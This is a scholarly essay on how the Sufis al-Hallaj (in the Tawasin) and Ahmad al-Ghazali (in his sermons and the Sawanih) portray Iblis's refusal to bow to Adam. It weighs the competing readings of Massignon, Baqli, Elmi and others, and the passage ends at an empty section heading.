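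Al-Razi exempts the angels of heaven from the bow, so he doesn't have to say that a superior ever bowed to an inferior. Anyone who believes that all the angels rank above Adam and that all of them bowed must say this. On this view, the bow cannot prove Adam's rank, and God may tell a higher creature to honour a lower one. Iblis could then have been right that he was better than Adam and still wrong to refuse.

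Al-Razi's argument from bodies awkwardly resembles Iblis's argument from fire, since both rank creatures by what they are made of and both put Adam's kind lower. But al-Razi was a human being ranking others above himself, and he was not trying to avoid obeying an order. His argument would also have helped Iblis little, because al-Razi considered him a jinn rather than an angel and based much of the angels' merit on their constant obedience.

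## Al-Hallaj: Iblis as a monotheist who would bow to no one but God

The Iblis of the jurists argues only that fire is better than clay. In *The Tawasin*, al-Hallaj gave him several more arguments, most famously that he refused to bow to Adam because he would bow to no one but God.

Al-Hallaj (about 858–922) was a Sufi preacher from Fars, in southern Iran. He won a large following in Baghdad and offended many other Sufis by preaching to crowds what they taught only to initiates. His most notorious saying was "I am the Truth". The Truth is one of God's names, so his enemies took this as a claim to be God, while his admirers thought that God was speaking through him. The authorities imprisoned him for about nine years and then executed him in Baghdad, perhaps as much because of court politics as because of his mysticism.

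### The book and its editors

*Ta Sin* is a pair of Arabic letters that opens surah 27 without explanation, and *Tawasin* is the plural. The book has eleven short chapters of compressed, rhythmic prose, with some verse and several diagrams. The sixth chapter is about Iblis.

*Louis Massignon's Notes on Kitab al Tawasin* describes the two sources of the edition Massignon published in Paris in 1913. One was an incomplete Arabic manuscript in London, which a careless scribe copied around the sixteenth century. The other, which Massignon traced in Istanbul in 1911, was a Persian translation of 1174 with a commentary, both by the Sufi Ruzbihan Baqli (d. 1209). Their arrangements differ so much that Massignon thought there must have been two early versions of the book.

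Massignon was cautious about who wrote the book. The *Fihrist*, an Arabic book catalogue of about 988, lists a *Ta Sin al-Azal* among al-Hallaj's works, and the title of the chapter on Iblis begins with the same words. Massignon concluded that the book contains at least the work in the catalogue, even if al-Hallaj did not write it himself. In one passage of the chapter on Iblis, al-Hallaj describes his own execution. The tense is ambiguous, so Massignon allows that a prisoner who knew the law might have predicted his punishment, but he thinks it more likely that a disciple revised the book soon after the execution. An earlier chapter refers to people who call al-Hallaj a master taught by the Lord, a phrase the Sufi Ibn Khafif had used about him after visiting him in prison.

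The main idea is probably al-Hallaj's own, whoever arranged the paragraphs. Baqli's commentary on the Qur'an preserves a separate dialogue between God and Iblis attributed to al-Hallaj, and Massignon finds the whole chapter's argument in that dialogue. Al-Qushayri, an eleventh-century Sufi scholar, also quoted two lines of verse from the chapter, without saying whose they were. References such as §9 follow the numbering in Aisha at-Tarjumana's English translation, where the chapter has 37 numbered paragraphs. From §19 onwards, her numbers are one higher than Massignon's.

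### Iblis and Muhammad

Al-Hallaj opens the chapter by writing that only Iblis and Muhammad had an established mission (§1). Massignon takes this to mean that they were to proclaim God's unity, Iblis to the angels and Muhammad to humankind. Iblis is then told to bow and Muhammad to look, and neither does (§2). The order to look comes during Muhammad's ascent to heaven, when, according to Qur'an 53:17, his eye did not swerve. That passage mentions no such order. Al-Hallaj seems to have added it so that the Prophet, like Iblis, would leave undone something God had told him to do.

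The comparison with Muhammad may help Iblis more than anything he says for himself. No Muslim reader would conclude that Muhammad sinned by not looking, so it must be possible for God to tell a creature to do something and be pleased when it does not. But the parallel is weak in one respect, because "Look!" could be an invitation or a temptation, while in 7:12 God says that He commanded Iblis.

Al-Hallaj also distinguishes Iblis from Muhammad almost at once. Iblis fell, and Muhammad saw further than he had. Muhammad calls on God as the one who turns hearts, and admits that he does not know how to praise Him properly (§5). In Massignon's reading, Muhammad takes refuge in God after his trial, whereas Iblis persists in his refusal. Massignon even suggests that the comparison shows Iblis to be the better monotheist, and that al-Hallaj's point is that humble obedience, rather than a clear grasp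 of doctrine, saves a creature.

In §6 the narrator praises Iblis, saying that nobody in heaven affirmed God's unity or worshipped Him as Iblis did. Iblis then worships in complete isolation. God curses him when he reaches "the double isolation" and questions him when he demands "the ultimate solitude" (§8). Isolation (*tafrid*) was a Sufi discipline in which the mystic cleared away everything foreign to the self to make room for God. Massignon's *Explanatory Notes on the text of the "Kitāb al Tawasin"* quotes al-Hallaj as saying that the first step towards tawhid is to give up isolation entirely. Isolation was a preparation that the mystic had to leave behind, and by that standard Iblis had carried it as far as it would go and mistaken it for tawhid.

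### "Not before another than You"

In the first exchange (§9), God tells Iblis to bow, and he answers, "Not before another than You." God asks whether Iblis will refuse even if His curse falls on him, and Iblis replies that it will not punish him. Al-Hallaj gives Iblis the motive that the early commentators had tried to remove, the worry that bowing to Adam would mean worshipping him.

Iblis does not mention an earlier order from God here, but he does in the dialogue that Baqli preserved. He asks God whether anyone else has dared to take away his honour as a worshipper, so that he should now worship Adam. In Massignon's version, he says that if God has ordered this, "it is after having forbidden it to me". This is the plainest statement of the problem that the Qur'an leaves out, which is that God has given Iblis two orders and he cannot see how to obey both. He tells God this before doing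 anything else.

God does not resolve the contradiction for Iblis, but replies that He will chastise him for ever. Iblis has already decided that the bow would be worship and that the earlier instruction takes precedence, so his question is an accusation and not quite a request for an explanation. He does not consider the commentators' view that the bow was a greeting, which would have removed the contradiction. A reader may still reasonably feel that he deserved an explanation, as the angels arguably did when they asked about Adam.

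In the couplet that follows, Iblis says that his denial affirms God's purity (§10). At-Tarjumana translates the next line as "what is Adam compared to You", which makes Adam nothing beside God and so supports the refusal. Massignon has "Who is Adam if not Thou?", which is closer to the Arabic, *man Adam illak*. If so, Adam is in some sense not other than God, and bowing to him would have been bowing to God. Iblis would then be unknowingly giving the best argument against his own refusal. Baqli read the line this way. He says that Iblis saw only Adam in Adam, whereas a real monotheist who stands before God sees no one but God.

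God next tells Iblis that he has become proud (§11). Iblis has just described himself as a humble lover, but he hardly denies the charge. He says that one glance between him and God would have been enough to make him proud, and that he has known God since before time began. He repeats his claim from the Qur'an, "I am better than him," and adds a new reason, that he has served God longer. He also claims that nobody knows God better than he does, and that God had a purpose for him before Adam existed.

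At the end of this speech, Iblis says that he must return to his origin whether he bows or not, because God made him from fire and fire returns to fire. This argument is closer to fatalism than to the claim about rank that he bases on fire in the Qur'an. Baqli is unimpressed by the whole speech and compares the plea to the excuse of cowards who refuse to join the ranks and wait for someone to force them. He also points out that God thought of Muhammad before He thought of Iblis, which undermines Iblis's claim to have come first.

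### Moses on Sinai

Al-Hallaj then has Moses meet Iblis on the slope of Mount Sinai and ask what prevented him from bowing, which is God's question in 7:12 (§13). Iblis answers that his declaration of a single beloved prevented him. When Moses asked to see God, God told him to look at the mountain (7:143). Iblis says that Moses looked after a single summons, whereas he himself was summoned a thousand times to bow to Adam and never did. If he had bowed, he adds, he would have become like Moses. Ahmad al-Ghazali retold the scene two centuries later.

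This is rude to a prophet, but al-Hallaj has some sympathy with it. The chapter begins with Muhammad, who did not look when told to. Elsewhere in the book, al-Hallaj ranks Moses below Muhammad because Moses settled for indirect knowledge of God. Baqli defends Moses because he was obeying an order. He adds that God was showing Himself both in the mountain and in Adam, so Iblis should have looked too.

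Moses objects that Iblis abandoned a command. Iblis replies, "It was a test. Not a command" (§14). He seems to mean that God spoke the words to find out who would refuse, and that the angels who bowed had failed. According to Massignon, the thirteenth-century preacher al-Maqdisi copied whole sentences from this scene without naming his source. In his version, as Bodman quotes it, Iblis says it was a command of trial and not a command of God's will. This is a little more careful, since Iblis admits there was some sort of command.

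One difficulty is that a command can also be a test. The Qur'an calls Abraham's readiness to sacrifice his son a test (37:106), and he passed it by starting to obey. Baqli similarly says that the order to Iblis was, from God's side, altogether an order, and that someone who loved purely would not have stopped to ask whether it was also a test.

The thousand summonses also make it harder to argue that Iblis was right to refuse. If refusal was the right answer, it is hard to see why God would go on asking after the first one. One would expect God to repeat the command if he meant it. The number may only be rhetorical, but other mystics told the story differently. Massignon writes in the *Explanatory Notes* that the Salimis, a school in Basra that defended al-Hallaj's orthodoxy, taught that Iblis refused once and bowed when God asked him again.

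### The curse as a form of attention

As further evidence, Moses points out that Iblis's face has become deformed. Iblis calls this "the ambiguity of appearances" and says that his inner knowledge of God has not changed. When Moses asks whether he still remembers God, Iblis answers that his service is purer than before, because he used to serve God for his own good fortune and now serves God for God's own sake (§15). He reinterprets each part of his punishment, saying that God banished him because he was a servant, isolated him so that he would not mix with the saints, and deformed him because God had amazed him (§16). Even if God burns him for all eternity, he says, he will not bow to anyone else (§18).

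The dialogue in Baqli's Qur'an commentary expresses the same idea more simply. When God threatens to punish him forever, Iblis asks whether God will look at him while He does it. God says He will. Iblis replies that God's gaze will then lift him above the sight of his punishment, and tells God to do as He likes.

It is a moving answer, and it makes sense of a lover who would rather have his beloved's anger than be ignored. But it also leaves Iblis unable to learn anything from what happens to him. He has already said that distance from God and nearness to Him are the same (§12). If he takes both reward and curse as proof that he was right, God has no way left to tell him that he was wrong. God has told him so in words, and he has decided that the words were a test. Iblis boasts that God still mentions him, and Baqli comments drily that God does pronounce his name, but in order to expel him.

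Baqli goes further and treats the whole speech to Moses as trickery. He cites a story in which Moses has just spoken with God, and Iblis asks him whether he knows he was really talking to Iblis. God tells Moses to drive Iblis away, because this is how Iblis usually speaks to the righteous. Baqli wanted to protect al-Hallaj's reputation, so he may be too quick to dismiss an awkward text. But he is right that al-Hallaj need not agree with everything he makes Iblis say. The passages outside these speeches are better evidence of what al-Hallaj thought.

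### "My companion is Iblis"

After the Sinai scene, al-Hallaj reports some theories about Iblis before his fall, when his name was Azazil. According to one, Iblis had two missions, to show the angels good works in heaven and to show humans and jinn evil ones on earth (§19). The reason given is that people know things by their opposites, as a weaver of fine white silk needs black cloth behind it (§20). This would make Iblis useful, and perhaps necessary. But al-Hallaj introduces the theory as something that "one said", so it is unclear whether he believed it.

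The next passage shocked people most. It has its own heading, which gives al-Hallaj's name in a different form from the start of the chapter, and it may once have been a separate piece. In it, al-Hallaj discusses honour with Iblis and with Pharaoh, the king who persecuted Moses (§21). Iblis says that he would have lost his honour if he had bowed, and Pharaoh says that he would have lost his if he had believed in Moses. Al-Hallaj says that he too would have lost his honour if he had disowned his teaching (§22). He concludes, "My companion is Iblis and my teacher is Pharaoh," because neither took back his claim when faced with fire or drowning (§25). Al-Hallaj did not take back his own claim when his executioners cut off his hands and feet (§26).

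Al-Hallaj praises Pharaoh alongside Iblis, so he cannot be admiring the two of them for being right about God. In the Qur'an, Pharaoh tells his people that he knows of no god for them but himself (28:38), which contradicts tawhid. Al-Hallaj must be admiring their refusal to back down, and Baqli reads him as praising their courage. But this does not quite fit Pharaoh, who declares his belief in the God of Israel as the sea closes over him (10:90). Al-Hallaj quotes those words straight after saying that Pharaoh never retracted.

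Midway through the same passage, al-Hallaj criticizes both Iblis and Pharaoh. When Iblis said "I am better than him", he "could not see anyone other than himself" (§23). Pharaoh, when he claimed to be the only god, did not think that any of his people could tell truth from falsehood. Al-Hallaj contrasts their claims with his own saying, "I am the Truth", which he justifies by arguing that those who do not know God should at least know His signs, and that "I am His sign" (§24). He thinks that his own "I" points to God, while Iblis and Pharaoh point only to themselves.

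He may have had critics in mind. *Explanatory Notes* mentions an early Sufi, Ibrahim ibn Shayban, who compared al-Hallaj's preaching to the claim of Iblis, apparently while al-Hallaj was alive. If the passage is a reply, al-Hallaj accepts that he is as stubborn as Iblis but denies that he is as self-absorbed. Baqli, though friendly to al-Hallaj, had doubts about this denial. He thought that neither al-Hallaj nor Iblis would have said "I" if he had seen God fully.

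### Whose choice it was

In the last dialogue God calls Iblis contemptible, and Iblis asks to be called a lover instead, since people despise lovers (§28). He says he has read in a "Manifest Book" that all this would happen to him. He then asks how he could lower himself before Adam, when God made Adam from earth and Iblis from fire. This time he is comparing their rank, as in the Qur'an, and he adds that he has served longer and has more virtue, wider knowledge and better works.

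God replies, "The choice is mine, not yours" (§29). Iblis enthusiastically agrees that all choices, including his own, belong to God. He argues that if God prevented him from bowing, God caused the refusal, and that if God had willed him to bow, he would have obeyed.

God and Iblis are probably talking about different things. God is answering a speech about who deserves honour, so He most naturally means that He decides whom His creatures are to honour. Iblis takes the remark as a statement about what causes his actions. The chapter's full title includes the word *iltibas* (ambiguity or equivocation), and this exchange is a good example of it. Al-Hallaj has turned Iblis's complaint in the Qur'an that God led him astray into a defence of the refusal to bow.

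In the verses that follow, Iblis asks God not to blame him, then asks for a reward and calls himself a martyr (§30). The two requests are hard to reconcile, since if he is free of blame because God made the choice, he cannot claim credit for it either.

The seventh chapter explains why Iblis thinks obeying would have been useless. It has a diagram of four circles, which stand for God's decree, wisdom, power and eternal knowledge. Iblis says that if he had entered the first circle, he would have faced the test of the second, then the third and the fourth. "If I had known that prostrating would have saved me I would have prostrated," he says. But he supposed that even if he got safely through one circle, he would not get through all of them.

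In Baqli's explanation, God had written a verdict on Iblis at every level: unbeliever by decree, accursed by wisdom, reprobate by power and blind in God's eternal record. A single bow might have dealt with the first, but the other three would have remained, so Iblis stayed outside and refused all four.

Ancient philosophers called this kind of reasoning the lazy argument. A sick man decides not to call a doctor, because if he is fated to recover he will recover anyway. The usual answer is that he may be fated to recover by calling the doctor. In the same way, God may have known that Iblis would be damned because He knew that Iblis would refuse. Iblis also admits that he was only guessing at the verdict when he made his decision, and someone who does not know whether obedience will save him has every reason to try it. Baqli therefore counts two offences, disobeying the order and claiming to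 have worked out what God had secretly decided. Later theologians took up the separate question of whether God can command one thing and will another.

### Five pleas

Iblis has now given five reasons for staying on his feet.

| Plea | Where he makes it | What it implies about the order |
|---|---|---|
| He may bow only to God | §§9, 12, 18 | It was real, but it conflicted with an earlier duty |
| God was testing him | §14 | It was not a command |
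| God had already chosen for him | §§28, 29 and the four circles | It was real, but God had decided that he would disobey it |
| He loves only God | §§11, 13, 18, 28 | He could not turn to anyone else, whatever it was |
| He is older, wiser and made from fire | §§11, 28 | It put a lower creature above a higher one |

The pleas from duty and from love are reasonably compatible, since a lover of God who believes that bowing is worship has both reasons to refuse to bow to Adam.

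Iblis's pleas that the order was a test and that duty forbade him to bow can be combined, although they look inconsistent because commands can't conflict if one of them was not a command. He might have reasoned that God had forbidden him to worship creatures, that God does not contradict Himself, and that the new order was therefore not sincere. This is the best argument for him that the chapter allows. But the first two steps support obedience equally well, since a bow ordered by such a God could not be worship. Iblis's conclusion makes him the only true monotheist in heaven, but nothing in the argument favours it over obedience.

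Predestination fits badly with most of the rest of Iblis's defence. He says he would have bowed if God had willed it, and also if bowing would have saved him. Yet he tells Moses that he will not bow even under eternal fire, and that he no longer serves God for his own benefit. If he would have given up his principle for his own safety, he did not hold it very firmly. In §15 he says roughly that eternal punishment has since purified his motives, but that would not justify his original refusal.

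Iblis's plea that he is older than Adam and made from fire does the most to weaken the case for him as a monotheist. If he objects to bowing before any creature, he would have had to refuse even if Adam had been older than him and made from better fire. The comparison only matters if he might have bowed to someone more distinguished. People often give a spare reason alongside their real one, so the plea does not prove that his monotheism is insincere. But such close attention to Adam is hard to reconcile with his claim to see nothing except God.

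The boast appears twice in the Qur'an, so al-Hallaj could hardly have left it out. He tried to turn part of it into a lover's pride in long service, but he also kept the part about fire. When he explained what went wrong with Iblis, he quoted the boast rather than the refusal.

### Did al-Hallaj condemn him?

The last paragraphs, in the narrator's voice, are hard to read as a celebration of Iblis. He is caught between the fire he came from and the light of his former position (§32). He is tormented by thirst where water is plentiful, his fear is a pretence, and his blindness is vanity (§33). Some of this hostility may come from Baqli, because the Arabic is very obscure and the English translation stays close to his explanation of it.

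The narrator then praises Iblis again, saying that the wisest mystics fell silent about him and that he surpassed them in adoration and in loyalty to the covenant (§35). The other angels bowed "for support", while Iblis refused because he had been contemplating God for so long (§36). But his case "became confused" and his thinking went astray, so he said "I am better than him". He stayed behind the veil, did not value the dust, and brought eternal damnation on himself (§37).

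Massignon concludes that al-Hallaj condemned Iblis in the end. Massignon connects the chapter with al-Hallaj's belief that a person comes close to God by keeping His commands, not by knowing what He has decreed. Iblis saw that God had decreed his fall and used this as a reason to stop trying to obey. Al-Hallaj kept the law, accepted that it would destroy him, and asked people in the mosques of Baghdad to denounce him under it. Both suffered, but on this reading Iblis's suffering was useless because he never submitted to God's order to bow.

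Some of al-Hallaj's sayings outside the chapter support this. In one, he says that if concern for reward turns a heart away from the sacredness of a command, that heart belongs to a hireling and not to a servant of God. This describes the Iblis of the four circles quite accurately, since he would have bowed if he had stood to gain from it.

Peter Awn, whose *Satan's Tragedy and Redemption* (1983) is the standard study of Iblis in Sufism, reads the chapter as a tragedy. In Bodman's summary of this reading, God punishes Iblis even though Iblis loves God passionately and does a necessary job by teaching people what evil is. Iblis is the ideal mystic, who accepts any torment because it is still a relationship with God. Bodman adds that both Iblis and Muhammad were "entirely obedient to God".

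The tragic reading explains the tone of the chapter better than Massignon's does. If al-Hallaj only wanted to condemn Iblis, he had no need to call him the greatest worshipper in heaven or to give him the best lines. Baqli tried to explain away the praise in §35 by saying that it described Iblis before his fall. Massignon himself thought this reading was forced and that al-Hallaj really did believe a true monotheist could be damned, which is itself a tragic idea.

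But the tragic reading is hard to reconcile with §23 and §37. "Ideal mystic" is a strange description of someone who can see only himself, and "entirely obedient" is Iblis's own opinion, which he can maintain only by denying that there was a command. Al-Hallaj attributes to others the theory that Iblis teaches good by showing evil. He also says that Iblis brought the punishment on himself, so God does not simply punish him "anyway".

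According to Massignon's list of what each source contains, the final paragraph is in the Persian version but seems to be missing from the London manuscript. The explicit damnation may therefore depend on Baqli, who was keen to see Iblis damned. The criticism in §23 is safer evidence, because the London manuscript has it and Baqli translated it in a different part of his work. It makes the same charge, that the boast showed a creature occupied with itself.

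Massignon is therefore right that al-Hallaj finds Iblis guilty, but the chapter gives less support to his view that the crime was disobedience. Al-Hallaj gives the refusal an almost innocent explanation, long absorption in God, and both times he passes judgment on Iblis, it is for saying "I am better than him". He plainly holds that a creature may not rank itself above one it has been told to honour. He is much less definite about what Iblis should have done with an order that seemed to contradict his monotheism. Moses calls it a command, Iblis calls it a test, and al-Hallaj never says who is right.

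## Ahmad al-Ghazali: Iblis as a lover of God

Al-Hallaj's Iblis gives love as one of several reasons for refusing to bow. Ahmad al-Ghazali, who preached in Baghdad nearly two centuries later, made love the main reason, and he had a theory of love to support it.

Ahmad al-Ghazali came from a village near Tus, in north-eastern Iran. He trained as a jurist and turned to Sufism while still young. His older brother, Abu Hamid al-Ghazali, was one of the most influential theologians in Islamic history. According to Nasrollah Pourjavady's Encyclopaedia Iranica entry, *ḠAZĀLĪ, MAJD-AL-DĪN Abu’l-Fotūḥ AḤMAD*, Abu Hamid asked Ahmad in 1095 to take over his teaching at the Nizamiyya, a famous college in Baghdad, and to look after his family while he was away. Ahmad travelled widely as a preacher and Sufi master, and died in Qazvin in 1123 or 1126. Not much more is certain. Lumbard, in *Ahmad al-Ghazali,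 Remembrance, and the Metaphysics of Love*, finds less than two pages of historical fact in almost a hundred pages of medieval biography.

### The sermons and the Sawanih

Most of what Ahmad al-Ghazali said about Iblis comes from two works. The *Majalis* ("sessions") are sermons he gave in Arabic in Baghdad, which a follower named Sa'id ibn Faris al-Labbani wrote down. Someone would ask a question, read out a letter or recite a verse of the Qur'an, and al-Ghazali would speak about it without preparation. Iblis as a lover of God was one of his topics. Labbani recorded eighty-three sessions, of which about twenty survive.

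Ahmad al-Ghazali wrote the *Sawanih* ("inspirations"), a short Persian book on love, for his disciples in about 1114. Its 77 or so brief chapters mix prose and verse. He says in the prologue that he will speak in allusions, and Pourjavady admits that his meaning is sometimes obscure. *Parables of the Lovers* (Ascione, 2025) calls the book's language "intoxicated" and contrasts it with Abu Hamid's "sober" and systematic treatise on love. Readers have to piece together any doctrine of Iblis from Ahmad's remarks as a preacher and a few hints in the *Sawanih*.

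Scholars once had a third source, *Bahr al-mahabba*, a commentary on the surah of Joseph. It calls Iblis the foremost monotheist and the greatest lover of God, because he would bow to nothing else. Pourjavady lists it among Ahmad al-Ghazali's works. Lumbard rejects the attribution because the earliest of the fourteen known manuscripts dates from 1523 and the commentary constantly quotes Sufi poetry, which Ahmad al-Ghazali rarely did. His argument is probably right, since a book by a famous author is unlikely to leave no trace for four centuries. Losing this source matters little, because Lumbard finds a very similar account of Iblis in the sermons.

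### The saying about learning tawhid from Satan

Ahmad al-Ghazali's most famous remark is that whoever does not learn tawhid from Satan is a heretic. It is famous partly because Ibn al-Jawzi quoted it to condemn it. Ibn al-Jawzi was a scholar of the Hanbali law school, and Afif, in *The critic of Sufism who became its archivist*, describes him as a star preacher in Baghdad himself. Kyureghyan (2026), in *Hanbali Criticism of al-Rafiḍa in Ibn al-Jawzī’s Talbīs Iblīs (The Devil’s Deceit)*, dates his life to 1116–1201, so he was at most ten when Ahmad al-Ghazali died and must have relied on written notes or on what older people remembered.

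The fullest study of these passages, Elmi (2019), in *Ahmad Ghazali’s Satan*, has the remark in four English versions.

| Wording | Where Elmi takes it from |
|---|---|
| "Whoever doesn't learn monotheism from Satan is a heretic (zindiq)" | The scene between Moses and Iblis on Sinai, which he quotes mainly from the modern scholar Hellmut Ritter |
| "who does not learn tauhid from Satan, is an infidel" | Ibn al-Jawzi's book on preachers and storytellers |
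| "whoever does not learn adherence to Divine Unity from Satan, is an unbeliever" | The modern scholar Annemarie Schimmel |
| "whoever has not learned tawhid from Satan is a dualist (zandiq)" | Ibn al-Jawzi's chronicle |

The differences probably come from the translators. *Zindiq* first meant a follower of Mani, who taught that light and darkness are two opposed powers, and later any heretic who passed for a Muslim. "Dualist" keeps a play on words that "infidel" loses, because someone who has not learned from Iblis that God is one still believes in two. With "dualist," the remark sounds more like a preacher's paradox and less like a ruling on who is a Muslim.

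In the Sinai scene, Ahmad al-Ghazali is commenting on something Iblis has just told Moses, and the lesson is only about not turning to anyone but God. Without the scene, he seems to be recommending Iblis in general, so Ibn al-Jawzi could have made the remark sound worse without changing its wording.

It is hard to tell how much of the exact wording depends on Ibn al-Jawzi. Elmi cites both the *Majalis* and Ibn al-Jawzi for the Sinai scene as a whole, without distinguishing what comes from each, but when he quotes the remark alone he cites only Ibn al-Jawzi or Schimmel. The attribution of the general view is more secure, because Labbani also recorded it and had no reason to embarrass his own teacher. But if Ibn al-Jawzi took his quotations from Labbani's notes, the two are not independent sources.

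Elmi's Arabic term for what Ahmad al-Ghazali was doing in these extracts is *ta'assub li-Iblis*, which he translates as the defence of Satan. *Ta'assub* is usually a harsher word, meaning partisanship or blind loyalty to one's own side, and an opponent would be more likely to use it than an admirer. The complaint was therefore probably that a Muslim preacher had sided with an enemy whom God warns people not to befriend (18:50).

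Ibn al-Jawzi's other work helps explain why this angered him. His best-known book is *Talbis Iblis*, "The Devil's Deception". *Ibn al-Jawzī’s Critique of Sufi Dhikr, Samāʿ, and Ritual Chanting* (Tamrazyan, 2026) describes it as a systematic attack on whatever he thought had strayed from orthodox Islam, including Sufi philosophy and ecstatic practice. A Sufi who named Iblis as his teacher must have seemed to him a perfect example. He also quoted the remark in a book about preachers, so he may have worried that an untrained crowd could easily conclude that refusing God was a higher form of worship than obeying Him.

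Ibn al-Jawzi also preserved a gentler remark, in which Ahmad al-Ghazali calls Iblis a poor fellow who did not know that "the claws of Providence draw blood when they scratch". Elmi reads this as a portrait of a tragic lover, though the remark does not mention love. Al-Ghazali pities Iblis for not foreseeing his punishment, which is hard to reconcile with other passages where Iblis welcomes his curse.

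### Moses is told off again

The Sinai scene has the same outline as in al-Hallaj, and Iblis again reproaches Moses for looking at the mountain. Iblis says he has never turned to another and is therefore a more upright monotheist than Moses. Ahmad al-Ghazali then adds his remark about heretics.

When Moses brings up Iblis's changed shape, Iblis replies that this is only a passing state. He adds that the more God loves someone else, the more he loves God. When Moses asks whether he still remembers God, Iblis quotes God's words to him, "upon you is My curse" (38:78), and points out that God put "you" and "My" side by side. Ahmad al-Ghazali ends by saying that Iblis's service, love and remembrance of God did not decrease after God rejected him.

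Pourjavady thinks Ahmad al-Ghazali took the scene from al-Hallaj's *Tawasin*, and Massignon believed that al-Ghazali read parts of that book aloud in his sermons at a Sufi lodge in Baghdad. Elmi finds no evidence for the readings, and thinks the two versions differ enough that the story could have reached al-Ghazali by word of mouth. One difference he lists is that al-Hallaj's Iblis criticizes Moses, while in al-Ghazali's version Moses only asks the questions. But in the scene as Elmi himself quotes it, al-Ghazali's Iblis does rebuke Moses. Elmi may have had a milder text from the *Majalis* in mind. If so, the rebuke comes from Ibn al-Jawzi alone and is less certain than the rest.

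The sentence about God's love for others has no close match in al-Hallaj's scene. In the Qur'an, Iblis resents the honour God has done to Adam (17:62). Here, hearing that God loves another makes him love God more. The statement is generous and removes the grievance he has in the Qur'an, but it also weakens his excuse. Elmi writes that Iblis refused out of jealousy, because he wanted all of God's love for himself. Both claims can be true, since a jealous lover may well love more fiercely when he has a rival. But if God's love for Adam increased Iblis's love for God, it is hard to see why honouring Adam at God's request should have been unbearable.

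Elmi, following the scholar Eric Ormsby, describes a love of God for His own sake that expects no reward. Iblis's confidence that his shape will change back also fits this description a little awkwardly, because a lover who believes his disgrace is temporary has given up less than one who believes it is permanent.

### Affliction and the archer

In the story that runs through the *Sawanih*, as Pourjavady summarizes it, Love and Spirit enter the world, and their union produces the lover, through whom Love tries to return to its original solitude. The lover sees beauty in the beloved and longs for union, but even in union they are still two. The journey ends when the lover has gone beyond the beloved and no longer exists as a separate being, so that only Love remains.

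Lumbard calls the *Sawanih* the first known treatise in Islam with a full metaphysics of love, in which everything that exists comes from love. Taraneh Wilkinson, who reviewed his book for Reading Religion in 2019, says his central claim is that love is God's own essence. Earlier Sufis had treated love as one of God's attributes, as a bond between God and human beings, or as a stage on the way to Him.

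This makes suffering almost inevitable. "Love, in its true nature, is but an affliction," Ahmad al-Ghazali writes, and any ease in it is only borrowed, because separation in love is duality and union is oneness. He seems to mean that a lover who is still a separate being has not reached what he wants, and comfort would only encourage him to remain separate.

Like al-Hallaj's Iblis, Ahmad al-Ghazali treats the beloved's cruelty as a form of attention. An archer has to turn his face fully towards the person he wants to hit and think of nothing else. He may be indifferent to everyone else, so the lover should be glad to be the target. In the accompanying verses, al-Ghazali asks the beloved to take an arrow with his name on it from the quiver, and offers his heart to aim at.

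The passage seems to be about lovers in general, and Elmi, following Ritter, applies it to Iblis. It fits him well because God spoke to the other angels as a group, but questioned and cursed Iblis personally and gave him a respite of his own. On this view, the curse is a distinction that none of the angels who bowed received.

The idea that the curse shows God's loving attention is more convincing as a description of how a rejected lover feels than as an argument. An archer may give the same attention to a deer, and the deer has no reason to feel loved. God, who knows everything, does not need to punish a creature to notice it. And if the curse is a kind of favour, Iblis can't count enduring it as a sacrifice. Elmi adds to this problem by listing the curse's benefits, which include a very long life and power over the world, so Iblis does get something in return for his love.

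### "By Your might"

The *Sawanih* passage directly about Iblis begins with the lover's high aspiration (*himmat*). Such a lover does not want a beloved who can be caught in "the snare of union", and chooses one who is out of reach. Ahmad al-Ghazali's example is the end of the exchange in surah 38, where God tells Iblis, "My curse shall be upon you", and Iblis replies with an oath by God's might ("Glory" in the English translation of the *Sawanih*).

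The Arabic word *izza* means might and glory, and also the quality of being rare and hard to reach. Ahmad al-Ghazali has Iblis explain that he loves this quality in God. Nobody is worthy of being needed by God or suitable for Him, because if anyone were, His glory would not be perfect. Iblis therefore takes his rejection as confirmation that he chose the right beloved, since a God who could be won over would be less worthy of love.

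This ingenious explanation of an odd oath also removes the comparison between fire and clay. If no creature is suitable for God, then Iblis and Adam are equally far below Him, and Iblis has no grounds for calling himself better, as al-Hallaj's Iblis still does.

But Ahmad al-Ghazali explains only the oath, not the vow to mislead humanity that follows it. A lover might accept rejection and admire the beloved more for it, but it is much less clear why he would then set out to ruin the beloved's other creatures. One could reply that Iblis is testing people on God's behalf and keeping unworthy suitors away from Him, though Elmi does not attribute this reply to Ahmad al-Ghazali.

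The passage also begins after God has sentenced Iblis, as do the archer image, when Elmi applies it to Iblis, and the closing words of the Sinai scene. The theory of love best explains how Iblis bears his punishment, but it explains much less about why he refused to bow.

### The other Iblis in the sermons

In several other places in the *Majalis*, Ahmad al-Ghazali keeps to the ordinary teaching, and Elmi cites four pages where he does so. There Iblis is a jinn who rose to the level of the angels. He boasts that he was made from fire and Adam from clay, and God will punish him for his obstinacy.

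Ahmad al-Ghazali adapted what he said to his listeners, which might suggest that he taught the ordinary view in public and the bold one in private. Lumbard retells a story from Isfahan about a man who wanted to receive the robe of a Sufi. Ahmad al-Ghazali sent him to a disciple, Abu'l-Najib al-Suhrawardi, to learn what the robe meant. The disciple listed all the duties that came with it, and the man lost his nerve. Ahmad al-Ghazali scolded the disciple, saying that everything he had told the man was true, but that a beginner who hears it all at once will run away.

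Both views of Iblis come from al-Ghazali's public sermons, as does the remark that shocked people most. A preacher with a secret doctrine would not have announced it to a crowd. Al-Ghazali may have varied his message with the question or verse that started each session, but this would explain when he expressed each view, not which one he believed.

Elmi's own solution is to distinguish two levels. He argues that Ahmad al-Ghazali did not reject the law or the theologians, but also followed a "religion of love" that went beyond them. Iblis is a rebel under the law but a faithful lover under the religion of love. This works as long as the two levels concern different things, since someone can break a law out of love. It doesn't work when they disagree about a fact, such as why Iblis refused. In the ordinary passages he refused because he thought himself better than Adam, but Elmi says that he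 refused out of love and "not because of his pride". Elmi can't keep this claim without treating the ordinary passages' explanation as a concession to convention.

A third possibility is that Ahmad al-Ghazali never tried to reconcile them. Lumbard describes his style as that of an inspired preacher and says that any order in his writings takes close reading to find. Such a preacher could use Iblis as a warning against pride in one talk and as an example of constancy in another. This seems the most natural explanation of notes that a follower took at unprepared talks. It also fits the famous remark quite well, because a person can learn something from Iblis without thinking him innocent. Iblis could have loved God and also been proud, so listeners could imitate his love and avoid his pride.

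### Elmi and Lumbard

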